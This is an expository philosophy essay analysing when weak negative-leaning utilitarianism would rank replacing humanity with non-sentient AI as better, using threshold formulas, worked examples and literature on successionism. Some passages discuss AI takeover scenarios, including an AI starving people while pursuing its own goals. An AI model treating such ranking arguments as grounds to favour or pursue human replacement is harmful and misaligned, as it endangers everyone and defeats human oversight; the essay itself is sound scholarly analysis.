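# Why Weak Negative-Leaning Utilitarian Views Rarely Favor Replacing Humanity with Non-Sentient AI

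## Weak negative-leaning utilitarianism and successors that feel nothing

Utilitarian moral theories rank outcomes by welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for the beings who live through them. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Weak negative-leaning utilitarians give suffering more weight, but still hold that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. People often confuse this view with harsher theories that have nearly the same name, which hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh at least some suffering.

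In a wide range of cases, a weak negative-leaning utilitarian would, as people usually expect, call it a loss if AI systems that feel nothing replaced humanity. All human happiness would vanish, and the replacement would presumably cause suffering of its own. But the verdict also depends on how much extra weight suffering gets and how much happiness human lives contain for each unit of suffering.

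### Welfare and how to add it up

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. A person with toothache is sentient, and a thermostat presumably isn't. "Happiness" here covers everything that feels good and "suffering" everything that feels bad, down to mild boredom, which is broader than ordinary usage. J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, compared happiness to a wet climate and enjoyment to rain, because enjoyment, like rain, can occur at a precise time. The sums below add up momentary feelings of this kind, good and bad, each weighted by how long it lasts and how intense it is.

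An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. If H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering, both expressed as positive numbers, a classical utilitarian scores the outcome as H − S. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian scores it as H − wS, with w greater than 1. The suffering weight, or exchange rate, w is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering.

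This section compares total welfare rather than average welfare. Smart asked whether a humane person would be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and a universe of two million equally happy beings. He preferred the larger one but admitted he had no argument for anybody who felt otherwise. Totals also work better for questions about extinction, because a world with nobody in it has a total of zero, but its average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The totals include only future welfare, because the outcomes being compared share the same past.

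### Ord's four grades

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against all forms of negative utilitarianism, which he sorts into four grades. These grades are useful whether or not one accepts his argument.

Suppose the residents of an island will have 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering over the next century. The alternative is the same island with nobody on it, and so 0 units of each.

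| Grade | What counts | The better island |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering | Empty, since 0 suffering is less than 10 |
| Lexical | Both, but no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering, however small | Empty, for the same reason |
| Lexical threshold | Both, but some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh | Empty if the 10 units reach the threshold; otherwise the inhabited island can win |
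| Weak | Both, with suffering counting more | Inhabited if w is below 10, empty if w is above 10 |

Absolute and lexical negative utilitarianism give the same answer here. They differ only when the options contain equal suffering. If the island's 10 units of suffering were removed, a lexical negative utilitarian would prefer the happy residents to the empty beach, and an absolute one would have no preference. Ord illustrates the difference with a utopia, full of love and joy and free of all suffering, that is about to lose nearly everything good in it, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. The absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to this loss, while the lexical one objects to it. But if the loss would prevent even one utopian from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, the lexical negative utilitarian would favor it.

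Ord cites David Pearce as an example of the lexical threshold grade. Pearce holds that no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. On a view like that, we can't judge the island case just by knowing that it involves ten units of suffering. Ten units from sprained ankles and homesickness might fall well short of the threshold, but ten units from a single case of torture might reach it.

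Only on the weak view does the amount of happiness always matter. With w = 3 the inhabited island scores 100 − 30 = 70, and with w = 12 it scores 100 − 120 = −20, against 0 for the empty one. Ord also allows for a nonlinear function in place of a fixed rate, so that ten times the suffering might need more than ten times the happiness to offset it. (Ord doubts that the weak view is even coherent without some common scale for the two, which is a serious worry about what w measures.)

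Ord separates all four grades from a position that can look like them in practice. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally (w = 1), but some believe, as an empirical matter, that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. If the island held 10 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, they too would want it empty. So a person can prefer the empty island because they weigh suffering heavily or because they think there is a great deal of it, and an argument against one of these reasons doesn't count against the other.

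The label is also confusing. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) reserves "negative utilitarianism" for the theory that the only thing to do is minimize suffering, and discusses the weak versions only in a footnote. Mogensen uses the term in much the same way. Most of the famous objections to "negative utilitarianism" therefore target the stronger theories, and working out how much of each objection applies to the weak one takes some effort.

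### Popper's remarks and Smart's ruler

The philosopher Karl Popper started the discussion in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. In his view, someone who suffers makes a direct appeal for help, but there is no similar call to increase the happiness of a person who is doing well anyway. He objected to treating pain as a negative amount of pleasure, and wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, especially not one person's pain by another's pleasure. He proposed replacing the principle of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

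Taken literally, that is an absolute or lexical view, since it allows no amount of pleasure to outweigh pain. But Popper, the theory's supposed founder, seems never to have held it. He was writing about politics. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he warns that the greatest happiness principle easily becomes an excuse for benevolent dictatorship. He thought governments should fight avoidable misery and leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. According to Ord, Popper later explained that the principle was only one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart thought Popper was probably not a utilitarian at all, and in a later essay, *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), he appealed to charity against reading Popper as a strict negative utilitarian.

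R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Popper, named the strict form of the view and raised an objection that critics still use. Smart imagines a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Whenever the ruler uses it, the people then alive would otherwise have gone through at least some suffering before dying naturally. Using the weapon prevents that suffering and causes none, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimize suffering must use it.

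R. N. Smart saw that Popper's two companion principles might seem to rule out a "benevolent world-exploder" as intolerant or tyrannical. Smart replied that we resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the explosion. In the same article, Smart observed that a stab in the back hurts only briefly, and usually much less than all the toothaches and illnesses the victim would otherwise have suffered. An absolute negative utilitarian can therefore accept a painful method of killing if it causes less suffering than it prevents.

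If the ruler holds fire, human suffering is S, which is certainly more than zero. If the ruler fires, it is zero. An absolute negative utilitarian needs to know only this to favor firing. Happiness doesn't affect either figure, so the answer would be the same if people were ten times happier. It would also be the same if the only suffering ahead were one person's toothache, because S would still be above zero.

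A weak negative-leaning utilitarian also counts happiness, H. Holding fire scores H − wS and firing scores 0, so firing is better only if wS is greater than H. Whether it is depends on w and on facts about human lives that the absolute negative utilitarian didn't need to know. R. N. Smart noted in 1958 that a utilitarian who wants to call the ruler wicked can appeal to the happiness likely to be found in many of the lives destroyed.

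J. J. C. Smart wrote in the 1989 essay that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only by sharing Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are, at least for the most part, more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that nothing close to Schopenhauer's pessimism is required, because the sum covers the whole future. Everyone now alive could be more happy than miserable, and the total could still be negative because of what happens to others later. The weak view needs even less pessimism to meet the condition, because it gives suffering extra weight. A future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is net-positive if the two count equally, but at w = 3 it scores −20.

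R. N. Smart's weapon kills only human beings, which Mogensen notes leaves a gap in the argument. Ending human suffering might not minimize total suffering, because animals suffer too and could fare better or worse without people. The simplest version of the comparison assumes that animals fare the same either way.

### Why the successors add zero

Non-sentient succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems that have no experiences, and so feel neither happiness nor suffering. The successors might run factories, prove theorems and send probes to other stars, but none of this would give them any welfare. Their total welfare would be zero however many of them there were.

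Changing w does not affect that zero, because the successors have no suffering for it to multiply. Classical utilitarians, weak negative-leaning utilitarians and absolute negative utilitarians therefore agree about what the successors contribute. They can disagree about the human future that the successors displace and about the suffering that the replacement itself causes, which is called transition suffering. Apart from transition suffering, the choice is the one R. N. Smart's ruler faced, between a human future and none. If only welfare counts, a planet full of the successors' industry is worth exactly as much as a dead one, though this can be hard to keep in mind because the two look so different.

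Enthusiasm for AI successors often comes from people who picture something quite different. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher and a classical utilitarian, wrote a newspaper essay in 2016 in favor of humanity stepping down. In the passage that Knutsson translates, the change starts with genetically improved people and continues with artificial intelligences, and the number of happy beings in the universe grows exponentially. Tännsjö invites the reader to imagine a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". (Knutsson adds that Tännsjö has not, as far as Knutsson knows, defended killing anyone to get there, and may have a slow and peaceful handover in mind.)

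Tännsjö's case depends on the robots being blissful. If they feel nothing but bliss, as he hopes, their total welfare is enormous whatever weight suffering is given, so a weak negative-leaning utilitarian could welcome them as readily as a classical one. If they feel nothing, their total welfare is zero, however many there are. Tännsjö's own classical utilitarianism would then count the handover as a loss, provided that the human future held more happiness than suffering without giving suffering extra weight.

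The current argument over "successionism", the belief that AIs should replace humans, works the same way. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary hostile to utilitarians at AI companies, describes their reasoning as a claim about AIs that could experience more pleasure per watt than people do. If the AIs were not sentient, this claim would give a utilitarian no reason to want them. Accelerationists, whom the commentary treats separately, want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use. Someone with those aims might be content with successors that feel nothing, but the aims are not utilitarian.

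### What the zero depends on

The successors must feel nothing good or bad. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen distinguishes AIs that are conscious but never feel good or bad, "literally emotionless robots", from AIs that have sophisticated agency but no conscious experience. Neither kind would add any happiness or suffering. Counting their welfare as zero, however, assumes that welfare consists only of how experiences feel, and philosophers disagree about that. Mogensen cites David Chalmers for the view that consciousness may be enough for moral status even without good or bad feelings, and Peter Carruthers and Shelly Kagan for the view that preferences may be enough even without consciousness. If unfelt preferences matter, an AI that gets what it wants might add to total welfare, and one whose aims are thwarted might subtract from it.

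The successors must also create no suffering beings (and, for the total to be exactly zero, no happy ones), which is a strong assumption. Knutsson, drawing on work by Brian Tomasik, argues that extinction through advanced AI is more likely than other routes to extinction to end with vastly more sentient beings beyond Earth, which the AI might create while expanding in search of resources. If some of those beings suffered, w would multiply their suffering in the successors' total, and a larger w could then make replacement look worse instead of better.

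Finally, only welfare may count. Knowledge, beauty and the survival of the human species have no value of their own, and killing people who want to live is bad only because of the suffering it causes and the happiness it prevents. Many people reject this, and R. N. Smart was somewhat inclined to as well. In a footnote, he wondered whether conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he conceded that the metaphysics of this feeling are odd. Even if we fully accept the assumption, it only ranks outcomes and doesn't settle whether anyone may bring about the higher-ranked one, by painless weapon or otherwise.

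## The argument against replacement and the weight at which it fails

Because weak negative-leaning utilitarians count happiness, it is easy to conclude that they must regard non-sentient succession as a loss. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human lives are net-positive, meaning that they contain more happiness than suffering.
2. Happiness has some positive weight.
3. The successors add neither happiness nor suffering.
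4. The transition adds suffering.

So replacement removes something good, puts nothing in its place, and hurts people along the way.

The third premise is true by the definition of non-sentient succession, and the fourth is hard to doubt for any replacement that people experience. But all four premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The earlier example of a future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering scores −20 at a suffering weight of 3. If replacing humanity would cause 5 units of suffering, replacement scores −15, which is 5 points better. All four premises hold in this example, since people have far more happiness than suffering before weighting, their happiness counts, the successors feel nothing, and the transition causes suffering.

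### The threshold weight

If humanity continues, the outcome scores H − wS, as before. If T is the transition suffering, replacement scores −wT, because it contains no happiness. Replacement is better when

−wT > H − wS.

Adding wS to both sides gives

w(S − T) > H.

Any human future worth discussing contains some happiness, so H is above zero. The left side must then be above zero as well, which requires S to be larger than T. In that case we can divide by S − T:

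w > H / (S − T).

The right-hand side is the threshold weight. Continuing is better at weights below it, replacement is better at weights above it, and the two are equally good at the threshold itself. If T is at least as large as S, there is no threshold, and continuing is better at every weight.

Someone could care enormously about suffering and still never favor replacement, because w multiplies the suffering of the transition as well as the suffering in the human future. If replacing humanity would cause as much suffering as it prevented, the two outcomes would be equally bad in terms of suffering, even for a person who cared a thousand times more about suffering than about happiness. The happiness in the human future would then make humanity's survival the better outcome.

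These sums treat a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering as comparable, which is controversial. Knutsson (2016) lists the conditions this requires, including a single scale with a true zero that measures both one person's happiness and another's suffering.

### A hundred lives

Suppose the whole human future is one generation of 100 people. Ninety of them have good lives, with 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering each. The other ten have bad lives, with 3 units of happiness and 9 of suffering each. Then

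H = 90 × 10 + 10 × 3 = 930

S = 90 × 2 + 10 × 9 = 270.

Without extra weight on suffering, this future is net-positive by 660 units, with 3.44 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If replacement were painless, the threshold weight would equal that ratio, 930/270, or 3.44. If replacement caused 30 units of suffering, the threshold would be 930/240, or 3.88.

| Suffering weight | Humanity continues | Painless replacement | Replacement with T = 30 |
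|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 0 | −30 |
| 2 | 390 | 0 | −60 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | −90 |
| 3.6 | −42 | 0 | −108 |
| 4 | −150 | 0 | −120 |
| 10 | −1,770 | 0 | −300 |

In the row for a weight of 3.6, the human future scores below zero, so it is worse than painless replacement but still better than a replacement that causes 30 units of suffering. Anyone whose weight lies between 3.44 and 3.88 should therefore oppose that replacement, even though they think this human future is worse than an empty one.

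More transition suffering pushes the threshold up, slowly at first and then very fast. At T = 135 it is 6.89, at T = 200 it is 13.3, and at T = 260 it is 93. Once T reaches 270, no weight favors replacement. The formula shows why if we rewrite it as

threshold = (H/S) × 1 / (1 − T/S).

The size of T matters only as a share of S. The threshold rises by about 11% if the transition causes a tenth as much suffering as replacement prevents, and doubles if it causes half as much.

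### "Any positive weight on happiness"

Every weak negative-leaning utilitarian accepts the second premise, including those who would welcome replacement. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a study of the ethics of energy use, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) call the weak view "weighted negativism". They multiply suffering by a number α and happiness by a smaller number β, both above zero, and add the results. Only the ratio of the two numbers affects which outcome ranks higher, so w is α/β. If α is 1, a happiness weight of 0.5 gives a w of 2, and a happiness weight of 0.01, which is still positive, gives a w of 100.

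In the 100-life example, with α set to 1 and 30 units of transition suffering, continuing scores 930β − 270 and replacement scores −30. Continuing is better only if β is above 240/930, or about 0.26, so happiness has to count for roughly a quarter as much as suffering. If someone counts it for a tenth as much, continuing scores 93 − 270 = −177, far below −30. That person prefers replacement even though they give happiness a positive weight and agree that people have more than three times as much happiness as suffering before weighting.

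How many weak negative-leaning utilitarians are like this depends partly on who gets the label. Knutsson applies it to anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness but still counts happiness, from people who care almost only about suffering to people who care almost equally about both. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, reserves "negative-leaning" for those who give suffering vastly greater weight. Nearly everyone in Tomasik's group would presumably give suffering a weight above 3.88, and so would favor replacement in the example. Many people in Knutsson's wider group would give it less. Arrhenius and Bykvist notice the same looseness in a common catchphrase, that it takes a fairly great quantity of happiness to outweigh a fairly small quantity of suffering. Some versions of the view require a great quantity, but the definition doesn't require this of all of them.

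If happiness has positive weight, continuing is better for any given w as long as the human future contains more happiness than w(S − T). But for any given human future in which S is larger than T, a large enough w makes replacement better. The slogan "any positive weight on happiness" reflects only the first of these facts.

The slogan may sound convincing because the usual examples involve so little suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist describe a case in which humanity can either end or carry on. If it carries on, one very old person will feel slight pain from a worn-out heart in the last minute of life, which they put at 0.1 units of suffering, and everyone else will enjoy 20 units of happiness. They use the case against a theory that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, on which humanity should be eliminated to spare that person the pain. On the weak view, the threshold would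 be 20/0.1 = 200 with one other person, 1,800 with nine, and 1.6 trillion with eight billion. Nobody is likely to weight suffering that heavily, so almost any positive weight on happiness is enough in this case, but that is because the future it describes contains hardly any suffering.

Arrhenius and Bykvist also hold that, at a minimum, a theory of this kind must not always let suffering alone determine whether eliminating humanity is better. The weak view meets this standard whatever weight it gives suffering, but suffering can still outweigh happiness.

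### Net-positive before or after the extra weight

The first premise means different things depending on whether we subtract suffering from happiness before or after giving suffering its extra weight. Suppose human lives are net-positive after the weighting, so that H is larger than wS. Then continuing scores above zero. Replacement contains no happiness and can't score above zero, so continuing is better however much suffering the transition would cause.

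The argument is valid on this reading, but its conclusion adds very little to its premise. H is larger than wS exactly when w is below H/S, so anyone who accepts the premise already accepts that their weight is below the threshold for painless replacement. Someone with a weight of 10 who considers the 100 lives will reject the premise for the same reason they reject the conclusion. Ord says that advocates of weak negative utilitarianism tend to hold that the average human life has negative moral value. They would have to be given an argument for the premise, and pointing out how happy people are won't be enough if they have already taken that happiness into account.

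Ord thinks that the average life contains a fair amount of positive wellbeing, and adds that it also has net positive moral value "if you think those things are different". Weak negative-leaning utilitarians do think they are different, because they give suffering extra weight, so a life with net positive wellbeing can fail to have net positive moral value.

Suppose instead that the premise compares the happiness and suffering in lives before suffering is given extra weight, so that H is larger than S. People with very different weights can agree on this, which makes it a better starting point for an argument, but it guarantees only that the threshold is above 1. With 100 units of happiness, 99 of suffering and a painless replacement, the threshold is about 1.01. A classical utilitarian, whose weight is exactly 1, would count the replacement as a loss, while someone who gave suffering 2%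 more weight than happiness would count it as a gain.

Replacement can also be a loss when the premise is false. Imagine a human future with 90 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and a replacement that would cause 20 units of suffering. Without extra weight on suffering, this future is worse than nothing by 10 units, but replacement is worse by 20. A classical utilitarian would therefore keep the unhappy future, and so would anyone who gives suffering less than 90/80, or 1.125, times the weight of happiness.

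There is a further problem with saying that "human lives" are net-positive, which is that the phrase doesn't tell us whether most lives are or whether the total is. In the 100-life example, at a weight of 3.6, each of the ninety good lives scores 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. These lives are net-positive even after the extra weight. Each of the ten bad lives scores 3 − 32.4 = −29.4. The good lives add up to 252 and the bad ones to −294, which leaves the total at −42. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian could agree that nine people in ten have lives worth having by the most demanding standard on offer and still prefer painless replacement. If only the ninety existed, the threshold would be 5. The other ten people have a third of all the suffering and about 3% of the happiness, and they bring it down to 3.44. (Giving the extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance, and not to every moment of suffering,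 would change these figures.)

The first two premises would be enough to support the conclusion if they were more specific. We would have to replace "net-positive" with an estimate of H/S and "some positive weight" with an upper limit on w, then check that the limit is below the threshold. In the 100-life example, it is enough to say that people have about 3.4 times as much happiness as suffering and that suffering counts at most three times as much as happiness.

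### What belongs in transition suffering

The transition suffering T includes the fear of people who see the replacement coming, the pain of anyone injured or starved in the process, and the grief of those who outlive others. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart listed similar harms from ordinary murder. The victim's family grieves and may lose its breadwinner, and a society without a rule against murder might become chaotic and miserable.

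Only survivors suffer these harms. If everybody died at the same moment, nobody would be left to mourn, go hungry or worry about being next. Killing half of humanity might therefore cause more transition suffering than killing all of it. This result is uncomfortable, but it is correct if we count only suffering at this point in the calculation. Killing everyone would also take away the happiness that the other half would have enjoyed, but that is a separate loss. Smart thought that, for a negative utilitarian, mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, since the victim is safe from further suffering. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian can have a good reason to mourn, because the victim might have been happy. But grief hurts whether or not the mourner has a good reason for it, so we include it in T.

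T excludes lost happiness because the comparison already counts it by crediting H to continuing but not to replacement. Adding it to T as suffering would count it twice and multiply it by w the second time. In the 100-life example, this would add 930 units to T, push it far past the 270 units of suffering in S, and make it look as though no weight on suffering could favor replacement. The loss of a happy life may be the worst thing about replacement, but nobody feels that loss after an instant death.

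S should include the suffering caused by later deaths, since these happen if humanity continues. Mogensen notes that if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time. Ord similarly points out that a mother who doesn't die now will die later, causing her family almost as much grief, and will grieve for others in the meantime.

If S includes the suffering of natural deaths, T must include all the suffering of being killed, even though everyone would have died anyway. Suppose that each of the 100 people would suffer 0.5 units in dying naturally, which accounts for 50 of the 270 units in S. The replacement kills them more painfully, at 0.8 units each, or 80 units in total. S − T is then 270 − 80 = 190, and the threshold is 4.89. If we set T at 30 because the replacement adds only 30 units to what people would have suffered in dying naturally,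 we credit it twice for preventing the same 50 units, and the threshold falls to 3.88. We could also subtract the 50 units from both totals, which gives 220 − 30 = 190 and a threshold of 4.89 again.

The wish to go on living is a harder case. A person who dies instantly and without warning never feels that wish thwarted, so if only feelings count, thwarting it adds nothing to T. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants might disagree. Against the charge that minimizing suffering means eliminating humanity, Arrhenius and Bykvist consider the defense that most living people want to live, so killing them would frustrate many strong preferences. They reply that a frustrated preference needs somebody who has it, and after the killing nobody does. They add that every future person will have some frustrations, and even small ones would add up to more than the frustrated wishes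 of the people now alive.

The second reply works against a view that counts only frustrations. It doesn't carry over directly to a weak view based on preferences, because that view would also count future people's satisfied preferences. The frustrated wish to live would be one more item in T, and the comparison would again depend on w.

### Painless, violent and gradual replacement

Painless replacement has the lowest threshold, H/S, because T is zero. R. N. Smart's weapon is the standard example. T is exactly zero only if the replacement is also unannounced, since people who knew the date would be afraid. A gentler method therefore makes replacement easier for a weak negative-leaning utilitarian to favor. In the 100-life example, someone who gives suffering a weight of 3.6 would oppose a replacement that caused 30 units of fear and pain but favor one that nobody noticed.

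If replacement is violent, the size of T relative to S matters. Ord writes that even if someone destroyed the world violently, the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering in everyday life. That seems right for a sudden catastrophe when the alternative is many more years of human life. If T were 5% of S, the threshold in the example would rise only from 3.44 to 3.63.

A replacement by AI might be gradual, though. Knutsson describes one possibility in which an advanced AI pursues larger goals, more or less ignores people, and uses up resources they need, so that they starve. If this took three years, and people had no happiness and suffered ten times as intensely as usual during that time, they would suffer as much as in thirty ordinary years. If we counted only people with forty ordinary years ahead of them, T would be three quarters of S, and the threshold would be four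 times as high as for a painless death, or 13.8 with the happiness-to-suffering ratio of the 100-life example. Someone who gave suffering ten times the weight of happiness would favor the painless death over continuing, but favor continuing over the starvation.

Nobody has to die early in a gradual replacement. People might have fewer and fewer children while AI systems took over their work, until the last humans died of old age. Knutsson notes that when the philosopher David Heyd discussed the painless annihilation of humanity, he mentioned only two routes, collective suicide and having no more children. If humanity ends because people have no more children, everyone now alive lives out a normal life, as they would without replacement. Their ordinary happiness and suffering appear in both outcomes and cancel out, so H and S cover only the people who would otherwise have been born.

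If we count only people alive today, gradual replacement prevents none of their ordinary suffering and can only add to it, through unwanted childlessness, loneliness in the last generations, or dread. S is then zero and T is above zero, so replacement comes out worse however heavily we weight suffering. The case for gradual replacement therefore depends entirely on preventing the suffering of people who would otherwise be born, and the main case against it depends on the happiness they would have had. Once we include those people, the threshold can be as low as it is for a painless death.

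A slow replacement could also cause more distress than a fast one, since people would have decades to see it coming. Alternatively, AI systems that cared well for the last generations might make them happier than they would otherwise have been. If G is this extra happiness, replacement scores G − wT, and the threshold falls from H/(S − T), which assumes that G is zero, to (H − G)/(S − T).

### One generation or a hundred

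The 100-life example has only one generation. Suppose instead that there would be n generations, each just like it, and that the replacement would happen once, at the start. Then H is 930n, S is 270n, and the threshold is

930n / (270n − T) = 930 / (270 − T/n).

In effect, the formula spreads the transition suffering evenly over all the generations that would have lived. With 100 generations and T = 30, this suffering comes to 0.3 units per generation, and the threshold is 3.45. A far worse transition, causing as much suffering as a whole generation would ordinarily experience, rules out replacement completely if only one generation would have lived, but has little effect if a hundred would have.

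| Generations | Threshold with T = 30 | Threshold with T = 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | None: no weight favors replacement |
| 2 | 3.65 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.83 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 3.48 |

The fourth premise, that the transition adds suffering, therefore matters if humanity has a short future but is close to irrelevant if it has a long one. It is also the premise people are most likely to agree on, since almost everyone would be horrified by the fear and pain of a violent takeover. That horror is a very good reason to prevent one, but for a weak negative-leaning utilitarian who expects humanity to last for thousands of years, it can't settle whether the outcome is better or worse overall.

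Mogensen makes the parallel point about happiness. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, and our descendants would be very numerous and have reasonably good lives, most of the value lost in extinction would come from lives that never begin, and only a small part from the loss of the billions now living. Most of the suffering that extinction would prevent would also be in those future lives.

A longer future hardly changes the threshold, but it greatly increases the difference in value between the two outcomes. At a weight of 3 with T = 30, continuing for one generation is better than replacement by 210 units, and continuing for a hundred is better by 12,090. At a weight of 4, continuing is worse by 30 units for one generation and by 14,880 for a hundred. Over a long future, two people with weights this close would agree that the stakes were high but disagree about which outcome was the catastrophe.

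These results assume that every generation has the same mix of happiness and suffering, and that the last happy life counts for as much as the first. Arrhenius and Bykvist reject the second assumption in the theory they propose, which limits the total value of happy lives but not the total disvalue of unhappy ones. On a theory like that, adding more generations with the same proportion of bad lives would eventually make the human future worse than nothing.

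Someone might object that the comparison covers too long a future, because if humanity escaped replacement this year, much the same AI systems would probably replace it a few years later. H and S would then cover only those few years. If the later replacement were equally painful, T would appear on both sides and cancel out, and the threshold would be H/S for the years gained.

Mogensen considers the same objection applied to extinction in general, where it would mean that extinction at any given moment is never a great tragedy. He compares this to a young person who absentmindedly steps off a curb and is killed by a bus. It would be absurd to conclude that the collision deprived them of very little because, if the bus had hit them slightly less hard, they would have died of their injuries a few weeks later. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Mogensen proposes that we instead imagine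 the cause of death completely absent while keeping as much of the earlier history as possible the same.

For non-sentient succession, this means comparing replacement with a human future in which the threat of replacement is gone. It isn't always clear what such a future looks like. Mogensen gives the example of climate change, whose risks we can't sensibly assess by imagining a world with no warming at all, because that would change too much of the past. A human future without any advanced AI might be similar. If the AI systems that could have replaced humanity would otherwise have stayed and worked for it, then H and S should include whatever happiness and suffering people would have had as a result.

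### N-ratios and E-ratios

Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, use a similar comparison to decide how best to influence the long-term future. They describe a person's outlook with two ratios. The normative ratio, or N-ratio, is how much more important the person thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones, so someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 thinks it is a hundred times as important. The expected ratio, or E-ratio, is how much good the person expects the future to contain for each unit of bad, so someone with an E-ratio of 1,000:1 is very optimistic.

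The good and bad things can include knowledge, friendship and injustice. But for a utilitarian who counts only happiness and suffering, the N-ratio is the suffering weight w, and the E-ratio is H/S. If the E-ratio is higher, then H/S > w, which means H > wS, so the future is net-positive after the extra weight on suffering, whereas it is net-negative if the N-ratio is higher.

This is the threshold condition with T left out. If T is zero, replacement is better exactly when w is above H/S, that is, when the N-ratio is above the E-ratio. If T isn't zero, the N-ratio has to be above H/(S − T) instead. In the 100-life example, the E-ratio is 3.44, and a person with an N-ratio of 3.6 would be above it but would still reject a replacement that caused 30 units of suffering. With a hundred such generations, the E-ratio would still be 3.44 and the threshold would be 3.45, so leaving out T would make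 almost no difference.

The two ratios were meant to help people choose what to work on, and few of those choices involve replacing anyone. A higher E-ratio favors work to prevent human extinction, while a higher N-ratio favors work to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale or otherwise improve the future. Someone who would never want humanity to end can still do the second kind of work.

Because the future is uncertain, the E-ratio has to be expected happiness divided by expected suffering, not the average of the ratios in each possible future. Suppose that two futures are equally likely. One has 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, a ratio of 100. The other has 10 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, a ratio of 0.01. Expected happiness and expected suffering are both 505 units, so the E-ratio is 1, and at a weight of just 2 the expected score is 505 − 1,010 = −505. Averaging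 the two ratios would instead give about 50, which wrongly suggests that even someone with a weight of 40 should be glad to see humanity continue.

The right method is to average happiness and suffering separately before dividing, because the expected value of H − wS is the expected value of H minus w times the expected value of S. This assumes that we should judge an uncertain future by its expected value. Mogensen leaves that open, and someone especially anxious to avoid the worst outcomes might reject the gamble even with a suffering weight below 1.

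## What an exchange rate between suffering and happiness measures

In the 100-life example, each good life had 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, but we never said how large a unit is. "Suffering counts three times as much as happiness" means that an amount of suffering matters three times as much as an equally large amount of happiness. To apply this claim, we first need a way to tell when some suffering, such as a toothache, is as large as some happiness, such as an evening with friends.

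Suppose we keep the unit of happiness but make the unit of suffering half as large. The same suffering among the 100 people then comes to 540 units instead of 270. Someone who gave suffering a weight of 4 must now give it a weight of 2 to make the same choices, because each unit stands for half as much suffering.

| Unit of suffering | S | H/S | The same person's weight | Score if humanity continues |
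|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 | 3.44 | 4 | −150 |
| Half as large | 540 | 1.72 | 2 | −150 |
| A quarter as large | 1,080 | 0.86 | 1 | −150 |

The happiness-to-suffering ratio and the weight shrink by the same factor, so whichever is larger stays larger. The threshold weight shrinks with them, because transition suffering is measured in the same units as S. Comparing numbers from different rows is misleading. For example, comparing the weight of 2 from the middle row with the ratio of 3.44 from the top row makes this person seem to oppose painless replacement, when they favor it in every row.

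The label also changes. In the bottom row, the person has a weight of 1 and counts as a classical utilitarian with a low opinion of human life. Calling anyone "negative-leaning" assumes a unit, and we need a reason for choosing that unit over another.

### What the scale must do

Happiness and suffering share one zero on the kind of scale Knutsson (2016) describes, and a feeling at zero is neither good nor bad. Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds it natural to say that eating bread is pleasant for the first four slices, becomes neutral at the fifth and sixth, and becomes painful past the seventh. The position of the zero can greatly change the ratio of happiness to suffering. A day with eight hours at a mild +1 and two hours at −2 contains 8 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. If the true zero is half a unit higher, the same day contains 4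 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.8.

The numbers must also support ratios, because w multiplies suffering, and that makes sense only if 10 units of suffering is twice as much as 5. Temperatures in Celsius don't support ratios. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. The numbers must also be comparable between people, since in the 100-life example we weighed some people's happiness against other people's suffering.

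The hardest condition to meet is measuring how large feelings are without judging how good or bad they are. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard imagines worlds with a single inhabitant, Smith, who is at −10 or −1 in one pair of worlds and at 1 or 10 in another, a gap of 9 units in each pair. We can ask whether the gap between the painful worlds matters more for Smith than the gap between the pleasant ones only if the numbers measure pain and pleasure. If they measure how good or bad Smith's condition is for Smith, the two gaps matter equally by definition.

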